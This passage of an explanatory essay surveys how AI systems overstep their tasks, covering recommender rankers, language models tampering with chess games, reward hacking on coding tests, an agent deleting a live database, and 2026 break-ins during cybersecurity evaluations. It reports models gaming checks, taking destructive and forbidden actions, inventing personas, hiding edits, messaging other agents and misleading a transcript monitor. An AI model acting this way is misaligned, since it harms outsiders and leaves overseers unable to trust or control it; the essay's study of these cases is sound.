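The far-sighted ranker got the most engagement by showing people posts that were worthless to them by their original standards. The short-sighted one also changed their tastes, though less, so a ranker doesn't need to plan ahead to have this effect. The penalty worked, but it reduced the far-sighted ranker's engagement by about 30%, which few companies would accept willingly.

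The penalty also needs a definition of harmless change, since people's tastes develop even without a ranker. Carroll and colleagues combined two standards, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would develop under a random feed. By the first standard, learning to enjoy opera would count as damage, and nobody can directly observe the tastes that the second requires. The designers of side-effect penalties had the same difficulty defining "otherwise".

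Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and they wrote that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured". A recent experiment on a real platform bears on this question but doesn't answer it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video service that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, it raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to rest, but only for randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

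Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the ranker had rarely shown celebrity clips to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little chance to learn that they would. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the ranker then showed more celebrities. If this is right, the campaign revealed a taste that already existed. But a ranker scored on engagement would have responded the same way if the campaign had created the taste, because its objective counts the engagement equally in either case.

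### What happens when researchers change the feed

Field experiments can show what rankers select and whether those selections affect readers. None of the following experiments tested whether a ranker raises its own score by changing people's tastes.

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker chose for each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated them all without knowing which were which. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Users liked the ranker's selection very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the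 ranker made people spend more time on the site, so it was increasing use while showing people political tweets they said they didn't want.

Ranking tweets by what users say they want only partly solves the problem. When the researchers did this, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new order left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

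These ratings describe reactions to single tweets, and lasting effects have been much harder to find. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes: a chronological feed in place of the ranked one, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, and no political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarisation. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the sites less, but it did not change their political attitudes.

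A possible reason is that the ranker had already had its effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranker off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

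The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranker was switched off. This plausibly explains why the 2020 studies found no effect, since they too removed a ranker that people had been using for years. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part.

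Replacing a ranker with a chronological feed is also a crude test, because it changes the whole feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the position of only one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. People who saw fewer of these posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

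The extension did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts. If this is generally true, ranking posts in a way that makes people hostile to each other does little to increase engagement, though a week may be too short to tell.

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by only 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

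The effect on the platforms was small too. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's ranking seems not to have been getting as much of its users' time as it could, so a less divisive feed would not necessarily have hurt the company.

Both browser experiments probably underestimate what a platform could achieve by changing its ranker for everyone. An extension changes what a few thousand people read on their computers. It gives a politician no reason to write a different post, so it can't undo the kind of change the Polish party described.

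## Chess engines and language models set the same task

A feed ranker can influence people just by sorting posts. A chess engine has fewer options, since it can only output legal moves. Engines have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and they still win only by moving pieces. In early 2025, researchers gave the same task, winning at chess, to language models that could use a computer, and some of the models tampered with the game. These models were much worse at chess than the engine they were playing, so their tampering doesn't show that more intelligent machines cheat more.

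### How a chess engine chooses a move

Stockfish, a free program developed mainly by volunteers, combines a search with an evaluation. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores each position where the search stops. In August 2020 its developers introduced a small neural network to compute this score, and in version 16.1 they removed the older handwritten evaluation rules.

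Suppose White can play move A or move B, and the engine looks one reply ahead. After A, Black has two replies, which leave White ahead by 0.5 or 0.3 pawns. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 0.3. The engine then turns to B, and the first reply it examines leaves White a whole pawn behind. It can reject B without examining Black's other replies, because B can be no better for White than that, and A is already better. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the engine look much further ahead in the same time.

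AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each position a value and each move a probability of being worth exploring. The search repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the move so far in position *s*, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *c* is a constant. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited the position, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times it has tried the move. The fraction shrinks each time the search tries a move, so the search also tries moves it has neglected. In competitive play, AlphaZero chooses the move it has explored most. In its first published match, it beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, while examining about a thousandth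 as many positions per second.

AlphaZero's network has outputs for 4,672 moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. Its search never included a move that broke the rules, so AlphaZero didn't have to learn to follow them.

As with the chess app in the first section, better play doesn't expand an engine's option set. It also doesn't change the world model, which only applies the rules to work out the next position. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points for version 19 over version 18, which corresponds to an average score of about 56% against the older version. But even an engine that had solved chess completely would have to play a losing move in a lost position.

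This assumes that the code listing the moves is correct. A program that learned to play the Atari game Q\*bert found a software bug and used it to collect points, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating*. If a bug let a chess engine leave its king in check, a stronger search would be better at exploiting the bug, but the result would still be a move on the board.

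### The 2025 experiment

In February 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues. Palisade expected reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to be more likely than earlier models to get around obstacles in ways people wouldn't want.

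The researchers told seven language models to win against Stockfish and let them act on the computer where the game was running. Each model also had a text box for its reasoning. Time magazine reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both models tried to cheat by tampering with the files and software that ran the game. In one run, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

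The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) made no attempt unless the researchers gave them hints. Three of them were also reasoning models, and o1 was more capable than o1-preview, so the experiment gave Palisade's hypothesis only mixed support.

Published accounts disagree about the number of runs. *Time* mentions hundreds of trials for each model, while BGR gives much lower figures for o1-preview.

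By BGR's count, o1-preview lost all 71 games in which it didn't cheat and won 7 of the 52 (about one in seven) in which it tried to. These counts imply an attempt rate of 42% instead of 37%, so the accounts probably classify some runs differently. A program that only maximised its chance of winning would have tampered every time, but on either figure o1-preview made no attempt in more than half of its runs.

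The rates are rough for other reasons too. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told Time that companies change their models without notice, so a repeat of the test might give different results. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary runs, which the researchers left out after the rate fell. OpenAI may have caused the fall by tightening its safeguards. The researchers also thought they had underestimated R1, because heavy demand on DeepSeek's servers left it less time to think.

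Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect.

### Did the instructions invite it?

Critics of the experiment argue that the models did roughly what they were instructed to do. They were told to win and encouraged to look around the computer first, and the prompt didn't mention a tournament or a test of chess skill. One critic imagines a man locked in a room who can get out only by beating a chess program, and argues that if he escapes by altering the game, it would be unfair to announce publicly that he cheats at chess. Programmers also edit chess positions for innocent reasons, such as checking that an engine resigns when it should.

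Defenders reply that most of the models left the game alone when given the same instructions, and that all of them know the rules of chess. The critic can fairly answer that the rules don't settle whether a situation is a game of chess or a puzzle that contains a chessboard. A more practical defence is that people will give agents vague instructions and access to their computers, so it is useful to know what happens, even if "cheating" is the wrong word and the agents are no more malicious than the boat-racing program in the first section.

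According to The Decoder, the researchers thought that describing the opponent as "powerful" might be enough to make o1-preview tamper. But o3 still tampered when the prompt omitted that word or the suggestion to look around. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also reports that describing an opponent as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge made little difference to how often models cheated in other two-player games.

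A second objection is that nobody could have won fairly. Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, let alone these models, so the only way to follow the instruction was to break an unstated rule. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *CheatBench*, using a similar test from another group in which an agent could cheat by asking a chess engine for help. The original prompt described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When they changed this to its "chess ability with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero.

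Each rate comes from only 20 runs, so a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, but the change for Astra is far too large to be chance. Both versions used Stockfish as the opponent and were equally hard. The task description must therefore have made the difference, which strongly supports the critics.

*CheatBench* also includes board games that largely answer both objections. Its 30 chess and 20 Go positions all favour the agent, which can restart up to six times. The prompt describes a tournament meant to evaluate playing ability, but it doesn't explicitly forbid engine help and still encourages the agent to look around. Phan and colleagues tested nine models from seven companies, then retested four of them at chess with "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt.

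| Model | Cheating attempts in chess and Go | In chess, with "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | – |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because only the first includes Go. But unclear instructions could plausibly explain why Astra cheated at chess, since it stopped when the prompt ruled cheating out. They don't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's behaviour well, because it still cheated in 26 of 30 games under that prompt.

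### Greater skill and greater access

Even if the cheating was real, the contrast with Stockfish doesn't show that intelligence caused the cheating. The language models played worse chess but had far more options. We can separate the effects of skill and access by imagining each kind of system with the other's options.

| | Legal moves only | Legal moves and commands that can alter the game |
|---|---|---|
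| Chess engine | Plays superb chess | Alters the game whenever that scores best |
| Language model | Plays weaker chess | Sometimes alters the game, depending on the model and the wording |

The usual comparison is between the top left and bottom right of this table, so it changes both the player and the access.

Giving Stockfish a command line would do nothing by itself. Stockfish already runs on computers full of files, but none of its moves refers to a file. Engineers would have to add commands to its option set and extend its world model to predict what they do. If they did, and the best legal move left Stockfish half a pawn behind while altering the game put it nine pawns ahead, it would alter the game. It would do the same if it were already two pawns ahead, because nine is more than two and its objective doesn't include fairness. With equal access, Stockfish would probably behave worse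 than o1-preview, which didn't alter the game in most of its runs.

A language model that could only submit legal moves couldn't tamper with anything. It would play as o1-preview did in the 71 games it played without tampering, and a more intelligent model would lose less often. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that an engine becomes dangerous as it gets better at chess. It also gives no reason to expect an engine to stick to legal moves if it could do more, since its limited options are all that prevent it from tampering.

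Roth and colleagues built their test around this difference in access. They took ordinary text games, planted ways to cheat, and added a simulated file system through which a model could find them. In their notation, the enlarged set of actions is

$$\mathcal{A}_{HV}=\mathcal{A}_E\cup\mathcal{A}_W$$

where $\mathcal{A}_E$ contains the moves of the original game and $\mathcal{A}_W$ the file commands. Three of the four kinds of planted cheat need the file commands. The fourth exploits a bug in the game's own code, which a model can discover by reading a file. Twelve models with these commands cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs.

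Skill at the games did not reliably predict how often a model cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the games it played honestly and cheated in 9.5% of runs. GLM-5.1 won 56.9% of its honest games but cheated in 25.9% of runs. Most models cheated more often on harder versions of a game. Greater skill at the task may therefore reduce cheating, because a model that can win fairly has less to gain from a shortcut.

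Greater skill at finding shortcuts, by contrast, can make successful cheating more likely. There are about 10<sup>99</sup> possible 50-character commands, and nearly all of them are useless. A weak model may never find a winning command that is available to it, or may try to cheat and fail, as R1 did. Roth and colleagues found that models playing runs of ten Wordle games often needed several games to discover a hidden file containing the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. On four tasks outside board games, Phan and colleagues found that older models came across fewer of the planted clues than newer ones, and acted on fewer of those they found.

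This is a problem for the second premise of the default argument, that more computing power improves the search through a set of options without adding to the set. The premise is true of a chess engine such as Stockfish. It is technically true of an agent with a command line, because the set of possible commands stays the same, but the number of commands the agent can use grows with its ability. Skill is therefore harder to separate from access in a general planner than in a chess engine.

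Neither of them explains why models with the same access and broadly similar abilities range from 0% to 100% in the board games. Training probably explains much of the difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the same test settings, the models exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often after this training. Some of this increase may reflect ability, since before the training the models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

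The software through which a model works also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues replaced the makers' own agent software with a general-purpose program, Muse Spark's cheating rate in board games rose from 50% to 94%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. A low rate for one combination of model, software and task therefore may not hold for another.

Stockfish's option set and world model, two of the four limits in the first section, are enough to prevent tampering, whatever its objective. The language models had neither protection, and nobody approved their actions one by one, so the only limit left was whatever their training had given them in place of an objective. That limit held for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the board games, where the model never tried to cheat, but failed in the creative writing test, where the model could look at another candidate's work and cheated every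 time.

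## General AI agents that overstepped ordinary tasks in 2025 and 2026

The chess experiment was artificial, and its critics could blame the instructions. But companies now use the same kind of model for ordinary work, such as speeding up a program or building an app. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do during a task, so most of the limits go unstated.

### Coding tests, a deleted database and a mining operation

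METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that the newest models were gaming its coding tasks. ("Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming.) In a typical task, an agent has to make a program run faster while a script measures its speed. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the answer the script had already calculated and returned it, so its program seemed almost infinitely fast.

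METR found behaviour like this in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. A likely reason is that the agent could read the whole scoring script in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 after such a run whether it had done what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

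| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which the model gamed the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| An explanation that Alzheimer's researchers will rely on the result, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so the samples were probably small and the differences between rows may be due to chance. But no wording brought the rate below 70%. The model could identify what people wanted, but this did little to change its behaviour.

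In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would keep live databases separate from the ones its agent used for development.

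Deleting the records didn't help the agent build the app, so the deletion looks like a blunder rather than specification gaming. A route planner can blunder too, but all it can do is recommend a bad route. Replit responded by removing the agent's access to the live data, which works even if the agent doesn't become more careful.

Around the start of 2026, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba published a paper about ROME, an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning to do computer tasks. During training, a firewall raised alarms about their servers. The researchers traced the alarms to ROME, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and was using some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been instructed to do either.

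This sounds like the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, but the paper's account is too short to confirm it. It doesn't show that the mining helped ROME with any task, and an agent trained on a vast number of human programs might start mining simply because many of those programs do.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

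Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had earlier exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained an administrator's powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company closed the gaps and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate.

Other companies then checked their own tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and the company soon found a fourth.

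The fullest account of any of these incidents is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examines its own four cases. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find hidden information. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment gave it access. The instructions didn't specify which computers were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

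| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Lost its assigned target, then broke into an outside organisation's systems | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |
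| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and in one run deleted a user's account | The company was real but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally broke its target, then entered an outsider's computer and read personal information | The computers belonged to the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

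Mythos 5 also spent part of its run looking for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. Money was clearly an instrumental goal, though the model sought it only for the exercise.

Anthropic at first took the talk of simulation at face value, but changed its mind after testing Mythos 5 in several ways. In one test, other copies of the model assessed each piece of evidence separately and judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

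The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when the researchers told it outright, in a line of computer output, that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

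A chess engine's objective doesn't affect where its world model places the pieces. But Mythos 5 seems to have shifted its description of the world towards whatever let it continue the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". More knowledge might not fix it, since the model could interpret each item of the same evidence correctly when it saw that item alone.

Opus 4.7 responded more to stated limits on access than to evidence that its target was real. In replays of its attack, it acted against the real company 69% of the time, and adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading of pages. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. When no limit was stated, the model almost never checked whether there was one.

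Stated limits also became less effective within a few turns. Reminding Mythos 5 which computers were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The internal research model stopped by itself, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. If its choices depended on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

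Anthropic's other main criticism of the models is that they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The finding about concealment does not extend to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also involved Mythos 5.

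AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried in late July to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person stopped the agent.

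### Faulty tests, training or generality

Anthropic first blamed the faulty test, and in July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. According to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it also wrote to Congress that the incidents resulted from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor security and the models' own behaviour.

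The test setups contributed to these incidents. The models in Anthropic's four incidents couldn't have reached anyone if internet access had been blocked. In two of the four, the assigned target had stopped working, so the models had no permitted way to get the answer. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

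But a faulty test can't be the whole explanation. AISI had left the internet open on purpose, so that agents could download tools. It did find that some of its instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, yet agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. And models that take the same test behave very differently. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise with no solution inside the rules, and a set of ordinary programming jobs that an agent could finish only by getting past the boundary of its closed environment:

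| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in programming jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal work, because the program running the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The second column still matters because those jobs had nothing to do with hacking.

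Training probably explains much of the difference between models. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game its rewards attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rogero cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, in which o3 increasingly prioritised the grading program over human instructions as its training went on.

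The history of Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with the claim that only an incompetent design would be dangerous. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards that choice as a mistake, because a later experiment with more of this practice lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Experienced engineers had made the choice after comparing both versions and seeing little difference in the tests.

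Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the behaviour. Its models showed milder forms of biased reasoning during training, but the rate didn't rise as training continued, so the rewards weren't obviously encouraging it. In a few faulty training tasks, Mythos 5 correctly concluded that a website was simulated and used this to excuse reckless acts. A model trained almost entirely in simulations may come to assume that it is always in one.

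The remaining explanation is generality. It made these actions possible, since a route planner cannot invent a person to vouch for its code. It also makes a list of prohibitions very hard to write. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. The designers of the coffee robot's penalties had the same problem with the kitchen door.

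However, more capable general systems don't always behave worse. Generality gives an agent the means to overstep, but it doesn't determine how often the agent does so. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and overstepped less in both of Anthropic's tests. Rogero reports mixed results from wider comparisons. Two studies found that more capable models game their tasks more often, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found that more capable models game their tasks less often.

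### How often agents hold back

Most agents don't do anything like this. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four. That result doesn't show how often agents overstep when they can, because most of those runs had no way to reach the internet. AISI's figures are easier to interpret. Ten of its 122 runs went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by an OpenAI model, and the other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs.

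According to Rogero, the research group Transluce looked at records of people using coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success or weakened checks in nearly 2% of the records. This is the best evidence here about ordinary use. The rate is high for software that millions of people rely on, although a severe case of overstated success is much less alarming than a break-in.

A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current systems strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He also thinks, less firmly, that rare exceptions could still leave an existential risk of more than 10%. Going from rare misbehaviour to catastrophe needs its own argument, and one of the people he debated doubted that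 step. But the UK test suggests that the exceptions cluster where a task is hard and an agent has a lot of access, which is also where they can do most damage.

Training seems to be helping. In replays of the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 usually backed off more often than the models that had caused them, and more readily admitted that the reasoning they were shown was biased. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies may only be training models to do well on alignment tests, and that outsiders can hardly distinguish this from real alignment. Anthropic's own results have a similar problem. The newer models did severe harm in the hacking exercise only when they wrote, correctly, that it was simulated, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had thought it was real.

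External limits also work in many cases. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had treated everything as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. When the researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about half of them. So the inspection that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on can also mislead defenders.

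Their argument about gradual testing also needs a correction. Testing exposed the bad behaviour, since every break-in by a Claude model happened during a test, but the tests themselves harmed outsiders. Anthropic's earlier checks had not shown that the models might misbehave this severely.

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from its models remained small, partly because the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

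METR reviewed the argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

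When a risk is judged low because models have limited capabilities, it needs to be reassessed with every new model. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

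## Designs meant to keep advanced AI bounded

If models go on improving, limited capabilities can't keep AI safe for long, so some researchers are trying to design systems that could become much more capable and still stay within bounds.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that advanced AI can be kept bounded for at least one task. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, work that can take biologists months or years in a laboratory. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold can only output positions for atoms, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It can't order chemicals or email a colleague, and a more accurate version couldn't either. But AlphaFold had about 170,000 known structures to learn from and a clear definition of a right answer, and much of the work people want from advanced AI has neither.

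### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed giving each system only a small set of options. In this model, called Comprehensive AI Services, one system translates, another designs engines and another checks the designs, all better than people can. Some services develop new services, so the whole collection can learn to do any task, although no single system pursues goals in every domain.

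Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains the idea with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers got better results by building the car, the crane and the gun separately. A service that ran presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than Photoshop can run a spreadsheet.

Drexler would allow a service to have a broad world model. A translator does better if it knows about politics and cookery, and it still outputs only a translation. But a service that knows about people might choose advice for its effect on them, which was the problem with the route planner that could see the driver. Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it. In the earlier example, the unlit lane would then score 30 minutes whatever the screen displayed, so a false display wouldn't improve the score. He concedes that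 competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

The reviewer was unsure how far this could go. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, has few past cases to learn from and needs common sense from many domains. Drexler accepts that such a service would need broad knowledge but doesn't think it would have to be an agent. The reviewer also wondered whether agents might be easier to train.

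Developers have since moved away from separate systems. In 2019 the review pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate programs, and that there was no reason to write one that did both jobs. But the language models in the chess experiments also translate, write code and answer questions about cafés, because training on a large share of human writing teaches them all of these skills together.

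A general model can still do a bounded job if the software around it restricts what it can do, as Google's and Replit's does. But somebody can loosen those restrictions on purpose or by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests. AlphaFold, by contrast, would still produce only coordinates even if it had an internet connection.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the objective instead, in a system called Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, a range of actions, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Their design keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and limits the actions to giving probabilities. In the formula from the first section, this means making *M* as good as possible and having no *U* to score the outcomes *M*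 describes.

The original design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The weight of each theory *T*, given the data *D*, is

$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid T)\times 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

where ℓ(*T*) is the theory's length in bits. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has to make the data about 1,000 times more probable to earn the same weight. The machine averages over theories, so when good ones disagree it should report a middling probability instead of a confident mistake.

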